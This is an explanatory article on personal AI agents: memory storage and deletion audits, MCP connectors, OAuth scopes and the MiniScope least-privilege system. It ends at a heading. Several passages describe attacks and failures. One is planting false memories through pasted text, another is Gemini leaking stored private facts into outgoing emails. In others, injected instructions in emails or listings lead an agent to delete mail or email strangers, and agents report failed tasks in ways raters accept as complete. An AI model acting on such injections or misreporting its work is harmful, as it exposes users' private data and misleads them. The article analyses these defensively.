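An agent can keep a copy of a fact in memory, or fetch the fact from the calendar, mailbox or booking site each time it's needed.

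| | Kept copy | Live fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Median search of 0.19–1.47 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' tests | Depends on the service and the number of calls |
| Staleness | As old as the last update | Current, if the source is correct |
| Deletion | The user must delete both the copy and the original | Deleting the original prevents future fetches |
| Exposure in a breach | Everything in the store, perhaps from several services | Whatever a stolen access token can reach until it expires or the user revokes it |

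Whether the agent should keep a copy of a fact usually depends more on how soon the fact will be out of date than on how fast the copy can be retrieved. On a small computer of the kind that could run an agent at home, Zhang and Ma measured memory searches of 8–87 milliseconds, a small part of the wait for an answer in most set-ups. Thursday's appointments can change within the hour, so the agent should fetch them when it needs them. The allergy changes rarely, and the only record of it may be one line in an old email, so it makes sense to keep a note.

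Neither storing data nor fetching it live is always safer in a breach. A memory file with 50 short notes exposes much less than a token that gives access to ten years of mail. But a full index of that mailbox is a second copy of everything in it, and a service's terms may limit how long the agent can keep that copy, as Google's do. Live fetching can also leave copies, because the results may stay in the chat history. For mail, a reasonable compromise is to store the few facts the user needs often and leave the messages where they are.

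### An audit of five commercial agents

The most detailed evidence on how commercial products handle memory comes from *FORGETMENOT* (2026), by Jarin, Le and Markopoulou. They audited the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika over about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026.

The researchers invented two people with 83 personal attributes each, ranging from a home address and favourite food to medical conditions and drug use. They chose unusual values that the agents were unlikely to guess. Software then posed as these people in chats with each agent and asked for help with tasks such as emails and budgets. The messages included the attributes in passing, with no request to remember them.

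Next, the researchers looked for each attribute on the user-visible memory page, in replies to general questions such as "What do you remember about me?", and in replies to a direct question about that attribute. They counted an attribute as stored if it appeared in any of these. They ran the tests with all memory in place, after deleting only the chat history, and 48 hours after deleting both the chats and the saved memories.

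The table shows the results for ordinary conversations. The first three columns give percentages of the 83 attributes after the researchers deleted the chat history but kept the saved memories. The last two give the percentage of replies to direct questions that revealed the attribute, before and after the researchers also deleted the saved memories.

| Agent | Stored | On the memory page | Revealed by direct questions | Replies revealing the attribute, before | Replies revealing the attribute, after |
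|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 71.1% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 30.1% | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 34.9% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Replika | 59.0% | 38.6% | 48.2% | about 26% | 13.4% |

Storing a lot about users isn't a failure in itself, since the feature is meant to remember them, and some users share details hoping the agent will use them later. The invented people also revealed far more in a few sessions than most real users would. A more serious problem is that users could not see much of what the agents had kept.

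Jarin and colleagues put this gap at around 20%, meaning percentage points. On average, direct questions revealed 42% of the 83 attributes, while the memory page showed 21%, about half as many. The gap varied widely between products. Claude had none, while Gemini and Copilot showed nothing on the page.

Asking the agent for a summary revealed only some of the attributes. ChatGPT's replies to general questions covered 31.3% of them and Claude's covered 6.0%. The researchers obtained some facts only by using more indirect or insistent prompts. For example, when asked directly, Copilot responded that it did not have a person's date of birth, but it gave the date in response to another prompt.

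In a second version of the test, each person pasted in text that contained phrases such as "remember this" and then asked for help with it. Storage rose from 39.8% to 65.1% for Copilot, from 31.3% to 47.0% for Claude and from 33.7% to 44.6% for Gemini. It rose only slightly for ChatGPT and fell for Replika. Claude stored no identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, from the ordinary conversations, but it stored half of those in the pasted text. A user who pastes in an email to get a summary may accidentally add its contents to memory. An attacker could exploit the same weakness to plant false memories.

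#### Recall after deletion

All five agents revealed some attributes after deletion. Averaged over both kinds of conversation and over direct and adversarial prompts, the rates were 17.8% for ChatGPT, 15.4% for Replika, 10.4% for Copilot, 3.7% for Gemini and 2.1% for Claude. ChatGPT revealed one person's bowel disease and drug use, and Replika revealed self-harm.

Copilot's results are puzzling because deletion made almost no difference after the ordinary conversations but cut the rate from 33.3% to 1.9% after the pasted text. Gemini's option to delete saved memories was unavailable, so the researchers could delete only its chat history. They also had no access to the companies' databases, so they couldn't tell whether a company kept a hidden profile or took longer than 48 hours to delete the data. A few correct answers may have been guesses, since some attributes, such as gender, have few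 common values, but guessing can't explain the detailed medical histories.

#### The Gemini email test

The researchers also tested whether an agent would put stored facts into an email to someone else. They tested only Gemini, because the other agents did not send email on their own in these tests. Gemini still had all its memories, including those it had stored from the pasted text. The researchers counted a fact as leaked if it appeared in the email but not in the current conversation.

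Gemini leaked the fact in question in 31.9% of tests. It leaked 59 of the attributes at least once, including a home address, a mother's maiden name and surgery after a miscarriage. It leaked identifiers such as passport numbers less often, at a rate of about 10%.

This result shows that a fact can reach an outsider from memory without the user typing it again. In the dinner errand, an email to the restaurant could include the sister's medical history when the kitchen only needs to know about peanuts. The test prompts were designed to draw out stored facts, so the result doesn't mean that a third of ordinary emails from Gemini contain private information.

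The audit covered two invented people using free accounts over two months. The products change often, so the exact percentages may already be out of date. The prompts were also fairly simple, so a determined attacker might extract more. GPT-4.1 judged the replies, and its labels matched human labels on 99% of a sample of 500.

### Moving memory to another provider

A user who changes agents may want to take the allergy note along. They can copy a prompt from the new agent into the old one, which then writes a summary of what it has stored, and paste that summary into the new agent. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* describes these steps and says they also work for a move from Gemini.

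Google's version began rolling out across the Arab world on 27 March 2026. It imports preferences, relationships and personal context, according to Google's *Make the switch* (2026). Users can also move whole conversations by downloading their chat history from ChatGPT or Claude and uploading it to Gemini, which may take up to a day (Google, *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*).

A summary is easier to check than years of chats, but it may leave things out. In Jarin and colleagues' audit, general questions about memory produced far fewer facts than direct ones, and an export prompt is a general question. The new agent may drop more facts during the import. According to Hjarni's *move chatgpt memory to claude*, a software vendor's guide, Anthropic describes its import feature as experimental, and Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. The sister's allergy is such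 a detail, so the user should check that it arrived.

Importing also creates a second copy, because the old provider keeps its own memory. The two copies diverge when the user corrects only one. A user who wants to leave the old provider completely still has to delete the memory there, then ask a few direct questions to check that the deletion worked.

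## How connectors fetch live data and carry out actions

To get Thursday's free hours and the restaurants' free tables, the agent uses connectors, many of which follow MCP.

### One calendar lookup, step by step

In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools to agents. Google's *MCP Reference* describes it as a proxy that sits between an outside service and an AI application and translates the service's responses into a format the application can use. Google runs a server for Google Calendar. To find out when the user and the sister could both eat on Thursday, an agent would use it as follows.

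1. The harness sends the server a `tools/list` request. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in plain language and an input schema, which sets out the arguments the tool accepts and their formats.
2. The harness adds these descriptions to the model's input, next to the dinner request.
3. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments. One option is `suggest_time`, which finds free slots across one or more calendars. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, it requires email addresses, a start and an end. The schema also tells the model to write times without a time-zone offset unless the user stated one.
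4. The harness sends the model's choice to the server in a `tools/call` request, together with the access token.
5. The server queries the calendar and returns a result, which the harness adds to the model's input.

Without its routine fields, the call looks like this:

```
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "suggest_time",
    "arguments": {
      "attendeeEmails": ["user@example.com", "sister@example.com"],
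      "startTime": "2026-12-10T18:00:00",
      "endTime": "2026-12-10T23:00:00",
      "durationMinutes": 120
    }
  }
}
```

The response might be:

```
{
  "result": {
    "structuredContent": {
      "timeSlots": [
        { "start": { "dateTime": "2026-12-10T19:00:00Z" },
          "end":   { "dateTime": "2026-12-10T23:00:00Z" } }
      ],
      "omittedAttendees": ["sister@example.com"]
    },
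    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The user is free from seven. The server could not check the sister's calendar, so it listed her address under `omittedAttendees` and found the free slot without accounting for her plans. A model that overlooks this field could report that both are free, when it should ask the user whether the sister is.

The official specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), distinguishes two kinds of error. A call to a tool that doesn't exist produces a protocol error, which a model can rarely fix. A valid call that the service can't carry out, such as a search for a table on a past date, produces a result marked as an error, with an explanation. The harness should pass the explanation to the model so it can correct the date and try again. A server can also return a question when it needs a missing detail or a confirmation. The harness collects the answer and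 resends the original call with it.

### What changed in July 2026

Before the revision of 28 July 2026, the harness and server exchanged an opening handshake before any tool call, stating their protocol versions and capabilities. The server could then issue a session number for the harness to include in every later request. *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026) notes that the handshake was mandatory but session numbers were optional for the server.

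This arrangement suited MCP's original use, which *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) describes as a single AI application talking to a program on the same computer. It caused problems when companies began to run MCP servers for many users. A large service runs many identical copies of its server, and a load balancer spreads incoming requests among them. A session tied each user to the copy that had started it, unless the operator built a shared store of sessions for all the copies. *The next generation of MCP*, by the hosting company Cloudflare, adds that operators had to preserve or move active sessions when they updated their servers, and that losing one copy could break its sessions.

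The new version of the Model Context Protocol removes the handshake and the session. Each request instead carries its own protocol version and details of the client (the part of the harness that talks to the server), so any copy of the server can process it, according to the maintainers' announcement on the protocol's blog (2026).

| | Before 28 July 2026 | Since 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening handshake | Required | None, though the harness can ask what the server supports |
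| Session number | Optional for the server | None |
| Which copy can respond | The copy with the session, or any copy with access to a shared store | Any copy |
| Changes to the tool list | The server announces them over an open connection | The list also carries an expiry time, so the harness knows when to fetch it again |
| Questions during a call | The server sends them over an open connection | The server returns the question, and the harness repeats the call with the answer |

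The calendar lookup looks the same to the user but can fail in fewer ways. During the transition, it can still fail if versions don't match, since the server accepts or rejects each request based on the version the request declares. Anthropic began adding support for the new version to Claude on the day that version was released, according to the company's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

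### Actions that take several calls

Reserving a table may take two calls, one to hold it while the user decides and one to confirm. Without sessions, the server needs another way to connect the two calls. The specification recommends a handle, an identifier that one tool returns and the model passes to the next. A booking site might offer a `hold_table` tool that returns the handle `hold_42`, and a `confirm_booking` tool that requires it. In a May blog post previewing the revision, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers argue that handles often work better than hidden session data because the model can reason about them and use them across tools.

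Handles can expire. If the site holds a table for ten minutes and the user takes fifteen to approve the booking, the confirmation fails. The specification advises servers to state a handle's lifetime in the tool's description and to return a clear error after it expires, so the model can start again. The server should also check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the handle. Otherwise, someone who guessed `hold_42` could take the table.

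If the connection fails just after the harness sends the confirmation, the harness can't determine whether the restaurant received the booking. Unlike a calendar lookup, a booking isn't safe to repeat, because a second request might reserve a second table. MCP tools can include hints about whether a call is safe to repeat, and Google marks `suggest_time` as both read-only and safe to repeat. If a tool has no such hint, the harness should treat a repeated call as one that could have a further effect, so the agent should check the user's existing bookings before trying again.

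### Six routes to live data

MCP is one of several ways to reach a service, and an MCP server for Google Calendar doesn't have to be Google's own.

| Route | What it can reach | Who operates it | Credential | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public search | Public web pages | A search company | None from the user | The page is out of date, or the fact isn't public |
| Direct programming interface | Operations that the service offers to developers | The service runs the interface, and the agent's developer runs the connector | Usually an access token | The service changes the interface, or the token expires |
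| MCP server run by the service | Tools that the service chooses to offer | The service | Usually an access token | The service rejects the agent, or the token expires |
| MCP server run by a third party | Tools that the third party builds on the service's interface | The third party, or the user on their own machine | An access token for the third party's app or the user's own | The third party has an outage or hasn't adapted to a change in the service |
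| Functions that phone apps expose | Actions that each app's developer makes available | The app's developer and the phone's operating system | The app's existing sign-in and the phone's permission | The app is missing or signed out, or lacks the function |
| The user's logged-in browser | Almost anything the user can see or do on the site | The user's computer, under the agent's control | The browser's existing sign-ins | The page changes, the site demands a new sign-in, or the model misreads the screen |

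Public search can find a restaurant's opening hours but can't read the user's calendar. An agent can read the calendar through a direct programming interface, but its developer has to write separate code for each service. MCP reduces that work because one harness can use any compatible server. The server may still rely on a direct interface. For instance, developers following Google's setup guide turn on both the ordinary Calendar interface and the Calendar MCP service.

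Google runs a separate MCP server for each of its Workspace products, including Gmail, Drive and Calendar. The guide covers two common failures. Google requires developers to register their apps as AI agents, and it rejects many requests from apps that aren't registered. Users may also have to sign in again about every hour if the harness has no refresh token, which is a credential used to get new access tokens. If the user starts the dinner errand at lunchtime and approves the restaurant in the evening, an expired token could prevent the agent from adding the booking to the calendar.

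Third-party servers vary in who handles the data. MintMCP hosts servers for Google's mail, calendar and documents, and a company's Google administrator must authorise MintMCP's own apps before employees can connect. This puts another company between the agent and the mailbox. Workspace MCP is an open-source alternative that people run with their own Google credentials. It avoids the hosting company, but whoever runs it must install updates and protect the credentials. Servers for the same service also offer different tools. Workato's *Google Calendar MCP server*, for example, has one for checking availability and another for blocking out time for focused work.

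On phones, Apple's App Intents and Android's AppFunctions let developers make parts of an app available as functions the phone's assistant can call. A restaurant app could offer a "find a table" function, so the assistant wouldn't have to tap through the app's screens. The assistant can do this only if the developer has built that function.

The logged-in browser works without the service's cooperation, but it gives the agent the broadest access of the six. It makes sense to start with a narrow calendar tool and the booking site's own connector, and to use the browser only if the site has no connector and its terms allow automated booking.

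### How much a tool returns

A connector's design limits what the model can receive, even before the user considers permissions. Suppose a user wants an agent to book dinner on Thursday, when they have a job interview by video call from six to seven. With the `suggest_time` tool on Google's calendar server, the model receives only the fact that the user is free from seven. The server's `list_events` tool returns whole events. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, an event can include its title, description and location, the attendees' email addresses and comments, attachments, and the passcode for a video call. The model provider would then receive the possible employer's name and perhaps the interviewer's email address, neither of which is needed to book dinner.

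Default settings also affect how much calendar data is exposed. If the model leaves out the dates, `list_events` covers the next seven days and returns up to 100 events per page. `suggest_time` returns at most five free slots by default, and it also works with a narrower permission that covers only free and busy times.

A narrow tool can leave out useful details. A calendar tool that returns only free hours doesn't show that an interview is at home, which might affect how far the user wants to travel, or that a later appointment is tentative. The agent can ask the user about these details when they matter, which is better than reading every event in case one is relevant.

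A connector can have broad access even when it offers a narrow tool. The calendar connector for Grok, xAI's assistant, can look up free and busy times or return full event details. xAI's *Gmail & Google Calendar* lists permission to read events as part of every connection. Using the free/busy tool limits what the model receives in that call, but the connector could still fetch the details of an event such as an interview.

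The same choice arises with email. In Google's example, a user asks what a colleague, Ariel, wrote about a marketing plan. The agent searches for her emails, retrieves the latest thread and summarises it. The model receives the thread even though the user wants only one point from it. A search for the sister's allergy could likewise bring in family news, as well as text from strangers that may contain prompt injections.

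The mail service could instead search the messages itself and return one line: "Sister is allergic to peanuts, email of 3 May." The model provider would receive much less data, but the agent couldn't tell if the summary had confused the sister with a cousin. Returning the original sentence with a link to the message would reduce that risk. Producing the summary on Google's own servers would also avoid giving another company access to Gmail messages, which a third-party server would have to read first.

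### The cost of a long tool list

Tool descriptions take up space in the model's input. Providers measure and charge for input in tokens, which are short pieces of text and have nothing to do with access tokens. If the harness includes every description each time it calls the model, the extra input is

n × t × r

Here n is the number of tools, t is the average length of a description in tokens, and r is the number of times the harness calls the model. As an invented example, suppose a user has connected ten services with 15 tools each. If each description takes 300 tokens and the dinner errand needs eight model calls, the descriptions add 150 × 300 × 8 = 360,000 tokens. Loading only the calendar and booking tools reduces this to 72,000. At $3 per million tokens, the cost falls from $1.08 to about 22 cents.

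Caching can reduce the cost further, because the provider can reuse its processing of input that hasn't changed. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore recommends that servers always list their tools in the same order.

Long tool lists also seem to make models less accurate overall, though the effect depends heavily on the model and the measure. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five models either every available tool or only those from the servers each task required. With the shorter list, the share of correct intermediate steps rose by about 2–4 percentage points for four models and fell slightly for GPT-5. They also checked the models' steps by running them in the simulated apps. On that measure, the shorter list raised GPT-5's score from 29% to 46% and improved two other models' scores, but slightly lowered those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2.5.

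Tools from different servers can also share a name. *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (2026) cites an evaluation of MCP servers that found 755 clashes over the name "search" alone. If the mailbox and the booking site both offer a tool called `search`, a query about the sister's allergy could go to the wrong one. The specification recommends that the harness add a prefix for each server, as in `mail.search`.

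Users and developers can keep the list of tools short by disconnecting services they don't use. Google groups its tools into smaller sets for particular tasks, and Workspace MCP lets users choose a core, extended or complete set. A server may also list only the tools that the user's grant allows, so granting less access can shorten the list.

### How often agents finish the job

Several studies from 2026 tested agents on personal tasks in simulated apps. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a computer with 17 signed-in web apps, including mail, a calendar, a bank and a restaurant booking site. Its 184 tasks are based on requests from OpenClaw users. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 130 tasks in 26 iPhone apps, with a simulated user who could answer questions. Wang and colleagues tested models, mostly from 2025, on 173 tasks with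 MCP tools for services such as Slack, Instagram and email.

| Test | How the agent acts | Best model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | Computer screen and command line | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.4% |
| Ning and colleagues | Phone screen | Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | MCP tools | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.4%, counting tasks with a score above 80% |

These figures can't show which route is most reliable, because the tasks, models and scoring all differ. Wang and colleagues deliberately made their tasks difficult, for example by removing details that the agent could find with its tools. The newest models they tested are also weaker than those available in December 2026.

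Tasks that involve more services are harder. Opus 4.6 completed 66% of the tasks that needed one app and 36% of those that needed seven or more. If every app added an independent 34% chance of failure, the success rate for seven apps would be 0.66⁷, or about 5%. The higher actual rate suggests that the failures are not independent. Some tasks may be easier than others, and some mistakes, such as stopping too early, can make a task fail regardless of how many apps it needs.

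Stopping too early was the most common problem. Jang and colleagues sorted 884 failures across the six models into five types, and in 77% of them the agent had either stopped before finishing or skipped an app that the task required. In the dinner errand, an agent might reserve the table but never add the reservation to the calendar.

In Ning and colleagues' tests, Opus 5 carried out 91.6% of the required actions on average, but it often got the details wrong. One request was to book the user's usual restaurant for the next day. The user's history identified the restaurant, but only the user knew the time and the number of guests. Across the tests, Opus 5 asked for 44% of the details that only the user could provide. Adding a separate step for questions made agents more successful, but also led them to ask more unnecessary ones. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) found a similar weakness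 in six phone agents, which completed 50.0% of tasks on average, but only 40.7% when the instructions left something implicit.

Even with connectors, the model has to choose the right calls, so these problems remain. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a meeting tool required a coworker's internal ID, which another tool could look up from her phone number. Weaker models skipped the lookup and entered the phone number or an invented ID. *PAUSE* (2026), another test of personal agents, found that the strongest models used tools well but failed when a task depended on hidden settings, restricted resources or a series of changes.

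Users may not notice from the agent's reply that a task has failed. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), raters who saw only the reply and the open browser tabs accepted 42–64% of failed tasks as complete, depending on the model. When the raters could also see what had changed on the site, they accepted 21–38%, although this second check covered only tasks meant to change something. After booking dinner, the agent should therefore fetch the reservation from the booking site and show the user the restaurant, date, time and party size recorded there.

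## What access the user grants and how small it can be

A connector's access token carries the scopes the user approved, which usually permit much more than one errand needs. To book dinner, for example, an agent needs the user's busy times on one evening and perhaps one sentence from one email. Google has a calendar scope limited to the user's busy times, but an agent that works outside Gmail needs access to the whole mailbox to read that one sentence.

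### From consent to token

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how an agent gets a token for an MCP server. For the calendar, the steps are roughly these.

1. The harness calls the calendar server without a token. The server refuses with error 401 and says where to find the authorization server, which signs users in and issues tokens. The refusal can also list the scopes the call needs.
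2. The harness opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser. The page's address carries the scopes that the harness wants and the name of the MCP server where it will use the token.
3. The user signs in, reads the list of scopes and approves it.
4. The authorization server sends a code back through the browser. The harness exchanges the code for an access token and usually a refresh token. It must also present a secret that it created at the start, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
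5. The harness attaches the access token to every later request. The server checks that the token was meant for it and covers the operation.

The last check stops a booking site's server from accepting a token meant for the calendar, or from passing a token on to another service. A server that runs as a local program on the user's computer takes its credentials from the computer's settings instead, so the user may never see a consent page.

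Anyone who obtains an access token can use it until it expires, so services tend to make these tokens short-lived. If the authorization server also issues a refresh token, the harness can use it to get a new access token without sending the user back to the consent page. Months after the dinner, the agent may still be able to read the calendar, unless the user has revoked the grant, normally in the service's account settings. Revoking it stops future calls but doesn't delete anything the agent has already copied into memory.

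### Consent comes before the task

OAuth suits an application with a fixed job. The developer of a photo-printing service, for example, knows before launch that it will need to read photos. But a personal agent's needs depend on what the user asks later and what the agent finds along the way. In the dinner errand, the agent needs the mailbox only if its memory has no note of the sister's allergy.

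Developers have mostly dealt with this by asking for every permission at the start. In the ChatGPT and Claude connectors that *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined, users approved a predefined set of permissions once, and later calls went ahead without further confirmation. This gives the agent standing access to anything the product might ever do. Custom MCP servers in Claude needed approval for every call, which interrupts the user constantly.

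A service's scopes can also be broader than an application needs. Cronofy, a company that links other software to people's calendars, needs full access to Google Calendar to create calendars and set the web address of an event. Google's consent screen therefore warns that Cronofy can permanently delete calendars. Cronofy says it has no code that does this, but a thief who stole the token could still delete them, because Google checks only the scope.

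### Starting small and asking for more

The Model Context Protocol rules let a harness ask for consent in stages during a task. This mechanism predates the revision of 28 July 2026, which clarified it. The harness should first request only the scopes listed in the server's 401 response. If the response lists none, the harness requests every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic functions, so if a server lists all its scopes there, the harness will request all of them at the start.

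When the agent later needs more, it goes through step-up authorization. Suppose the agent has permission to see busy times and now tries to add the dinner to the calendar. A server that follows the rules would refuse with a response like this one, shown without its routine fields and with a shortened scope name:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="calendar.events",
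                         error_description="Permission to edit events required"
```

The harness adds the new scope to those it has already requested, sends the user back to the consent page with the combined list, and retries the call. It should stop retrying after a few attempts. The server should list all the missing scopes at once so that the user doesn't have to go through consent several times for a single operation.

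Earlier versions of the protocol did not tell clients to combine the old and new scopes. In WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, a software company's account of building the feature, the server asked only for the scope that each operation needed, and the client requested only that scope. A token for writing therefore replaced the token for reading, the next read failed, and the client got stuck in an endless loop.

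Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that step-up authorization and refresh tokens are long-established parts of OAuth. The MCP revision clarifies how to use them for agents, whose tasks can run for a long time and need extra privileges as new information arrives.

Step-up authorization has two drawbacks for personal agents. The user has to be available to approve each new scope, so a request may hold up a booking until the user next looks at their phone. The flow also never removes the scopes it adds, so an agent that gets calendar access to add one dinner can keep editing events until the grant ends.

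### The dinner in Google's scopes

Google's *CalendarScopes* lists 17 scopes for Calendar, and Google publishes a similar list for Gmail. The table shows the scopes most relevant to the dinner.

| Scope | Use in the errand | What it permits beyond the errand |
|---|---|---|
| `calendar.freebusy` | Finding out when the user is busy on Thursday | Seeing busy times on every other day |
| `calendar.events.readonly` | The same | Reading the details of every event on all the user's calendars |
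| `calendar.events` | Adding the dinner | Reading and editing every other event |
| `gmail.readonly` | Finding the sentence about peanuts | Reading every message, and the mail settings |
| `gmail.send` | Emailing the sister | Sending email to anyone in the user's name |

The free/busy scope is the closest fit. Sanooei explains in *Google Calendar API Free/Busy Query* that a free/busy query returns only the start and end of each busy period, with no titles, guests or locations. The agent would see Thursday's job interview only as a block from six to seven. The scope still covers the whole calendar, so an agent could work out the user's routine over several months.

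Adding the dinner requires more access. Google's *Events* reference lists four scopes, any one of which allows an application to create an event. The broadest gives full access to the user's calendars, including the ability to share and delete them. `calendar.events` covers events on all the calendars, and `calendar.events.owned` covers only events on calendars the user owns, which excludes one that a colleague has shared. The fourth, `calendar.app.created`, lets the agent create a separate calendar and manage the events on it. An agent with this scope and free/busy access could add the dinner without being able to read or change any of the user's existing events. The dinner would then be on a second calendar, which seems a minor drawback.

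Gmail has no equivalent for reading messages. The `gmail.metadata` scope gives access to a message's headers and labels but not its body, so the agent could see that the sister wrote on 3 May but not that she mentioned peanuts.

Google sorts Gmail scopes by sensitivity, which determines how closely it checks an application before release. Permission to send email is "sensitive", while permission to read only headers and labels is in the stricter "restricted" class. That order makes sense if the main concern is how much data an application can collect, but sending email could be the greater danger for an agent that may follow an instruction hidden in a restaurant's listing.

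### A formal account of "smaller"

Comparing grants precisely requires some notation, which Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, sets out. Let M(s) be the set of operations that scope s permits. Scope s is no broader than scope t when everything s permits, t also permits:

s ≤ t when M(s) ⊆ M(t)

A grant F is a set of scopes. It permits A(F), the union of M(s) for every scope s in F. A task T is a set of operations, and the grant suffices for the task when

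T ⊆ A(F)

The operations in A(F) but not in T are the excess, which the agent could perform by mistake or under an attacker's influence. Least privilege means choosing a sufficient grant with as little excess as possible.

As a simplified example, suppose a calendar has only four operations: seeing busy times (b), reading event details (r), writing events (w) and deleting a whole calendar (x). Treat permission to read events as including permission to see busy times. Then

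- M(`calendar.freebusy`) = {b}
- M(`calendar.events.readonly`) = {b, r}
- M(`calendar.events`) = {b, r, w}
- M(`calendar`) = {b, r, w, x}

Each set contains the one before it, so the four scopes form a chain. If the agent only has to find a free evening, T = {b} and the free/busy scope fits exactly. If it must also record the dinner, T = {b, w}. The smallest sufficient grant in this chain is then `calendar.events`, and its excess is {r}, which lets the agent read about the interview.

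The definition counts kinds of operation, regardless of the data they apply to. Creating an event is the same operation whether the agent adds it to the user's main calendar or to a calendar of its own. M(s) therefore doesn't reflect the advantage of `calendar.app.created`.

### MiniScope: computing the smallest grant

MiniScope, which Zhu and colleagues built at Berkeley and IBM, applies this idea automatically. It sits between the agent and the connected services and starts with no permissions. When a request arrives, the agent submits the calls it plans to make. MiniScope works out the smallest set of scopes that covers them and asks the user for any not yet granted. The user can allow a scope once, for the current session or always, or refuse it. Session permissions expire when the session ends, so they don't accumulate as permissions do under step-up authorization.

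MiniScope compares scopes using each service's public documentation. It places one scope below another when the API methods (functions a service offers to software) that the first permits are a subset of those the second permits. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can be reached through more than one branch of the resulting hierarchy. For example, an application can fetch a calendar's title and other properties with either `calendar.readonly` or `calendar.calendars.readonly`. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can therefore produce a poor combination, because a scope that the plan needs for one call may already cover another.

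MiniScope instead considers the whole plan as an integer program, a kind of optimisation problem in which each choice is a whole number. The variable xᵥ is 1 if the grant includes scope v and 0 if it doesn't. The program minimises

Σ cost(v) × xᵥ

on the condition that, for every call in the plan, the grant includes at least one scope that permits it. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it permits. If the user has already granted a scope, the program fixes its variable at 1 and looks for the cheapest addition.

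The program compares sets of scopes by adding up the number of methods each scope permits. One weakness of this approach is that it counts a method twice when two scopes both permit it. Suppose scopes P and Q permit four methods each and share two, while R permits seven, including all of theirs. Together P and Q permit only six methods, but their total is eight, so the program selects R.

MiniScope's cost function also does not account for whose data a method can reach. In its hierarchy, `calendar.events.owned` ranks above `calendar.events` because it permits more methods, even though it applies only to the user's own calendars. To add a dinner, MiniScope would therefore choose `calendar.events`, which also reaches calendars other people have shared. Zhu and colleagues allow for other cost functions, and a personal agent probably needs one that accounts for the data.

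#### Tests on ten applications

The researchers tested MiniScope on the published methods and scopes of ten applications: Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive, Google Storage, Outlook mail, Outlook calendar, Zoom, Notion, Slack and Dropbox. Each has between 32 and 247 methods, many more than the simulated applications in earlier tests had. A language model wrote the user requests, because few real ones are public.

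A model can choose the permissions instead of the integer program. Zhu and colleagues gave five models each plan and a list of which scopes permit which methods, and told them to grant as little as possible. The three proprietary models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 70–83% optimality, and the two open models reached 20–34%. The proprietary models' grants were usually sufficient but too broad. For plans involving several applications, Claude's choices permitted 1.47 times as many methods as MiniScope's on average, and GPT-5's permitted 1.12 times as many.

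"Optimal" here means matching the cost of MiniScope's solution. A model that chose `calendar.events.owned` to protect shared calendars would have counted as over-privileged. This scoring may explain part of the high mismatch rate for Google Calendar, although models also did badly on other services with deep hierarchies, such as Google Drive.

Computing the grant with MiniScope added 1–6% to the time the agent took, excluding users' response time. Having a model choose the grant was far slower. For plans across several applications, the whole request took 20.5 seconds with the model choosing and 5.2 seconds with MiniScope. The model's choice also cost about six US cents extra each time.

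#### Six connectors with more access than they used

Zhu and colleagues also compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with the smallest set that would support the connectors' listed functions. Six of the nine connectors they compared requested more than they needed.

| Connector | Methods permitted by the requested scopes | Methods permitted by the smallest sufficient scopes |
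|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google files | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

In 2025, OpenAI described ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors as read-only, but their scopes allowed ChatGPT to change and delete emails and events. Claude's permission to modify and delete Google files was optional. The connectors have gained functions since then, so these details no longer describe the current products. They show that a product's description of what it does is a poor guide to what its token allows. Users can check the list on the consent page instead.

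#### How often MiniScope would ask

To estimate the burden on users, the researchers had a language model generate three months of typical Gmail requests and simulated several kinds of user. They estimated a confirmation rate of 18–60%, depending on the user. This range seems to leave out the simulated user who always chose "Always allow" and had to confirm only the first few requests. A simulated user with security-conscious instructions confirmed a quarter as often as under a system that asked about each method separately.

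Even the low end is a lot for a daily assistant. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether users would read the prompts or approve them by reflex. The same question arises when an agent asks for approval of single actions.

#### Attacks that stay within the grant

In the researchers' example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about a film night, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent, which has read-only access, adds the deletion to its plan. MiniScope then asks the user for permission to send and delete mail. The user sees that deletion has nothing to do with the request and refuses.

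This defence fails if the harmful action needs no new scope. Suppose the user has allowed the agent to send mail so it can invite the sister to dinner. An instruction hidden in a restaurant's listing could make the agent email a stranger, and MiniScope would let the message through because the same scope covers both the invitation and the email to the stranger. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

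MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and forwards only the calls the user has permitted. But those credentials may allow much more than the current session's permissions do. An attacker who stole them from MiniScope's storage could make any call to the connected service that the credentials' scopes cover.

### When no grant is smallest

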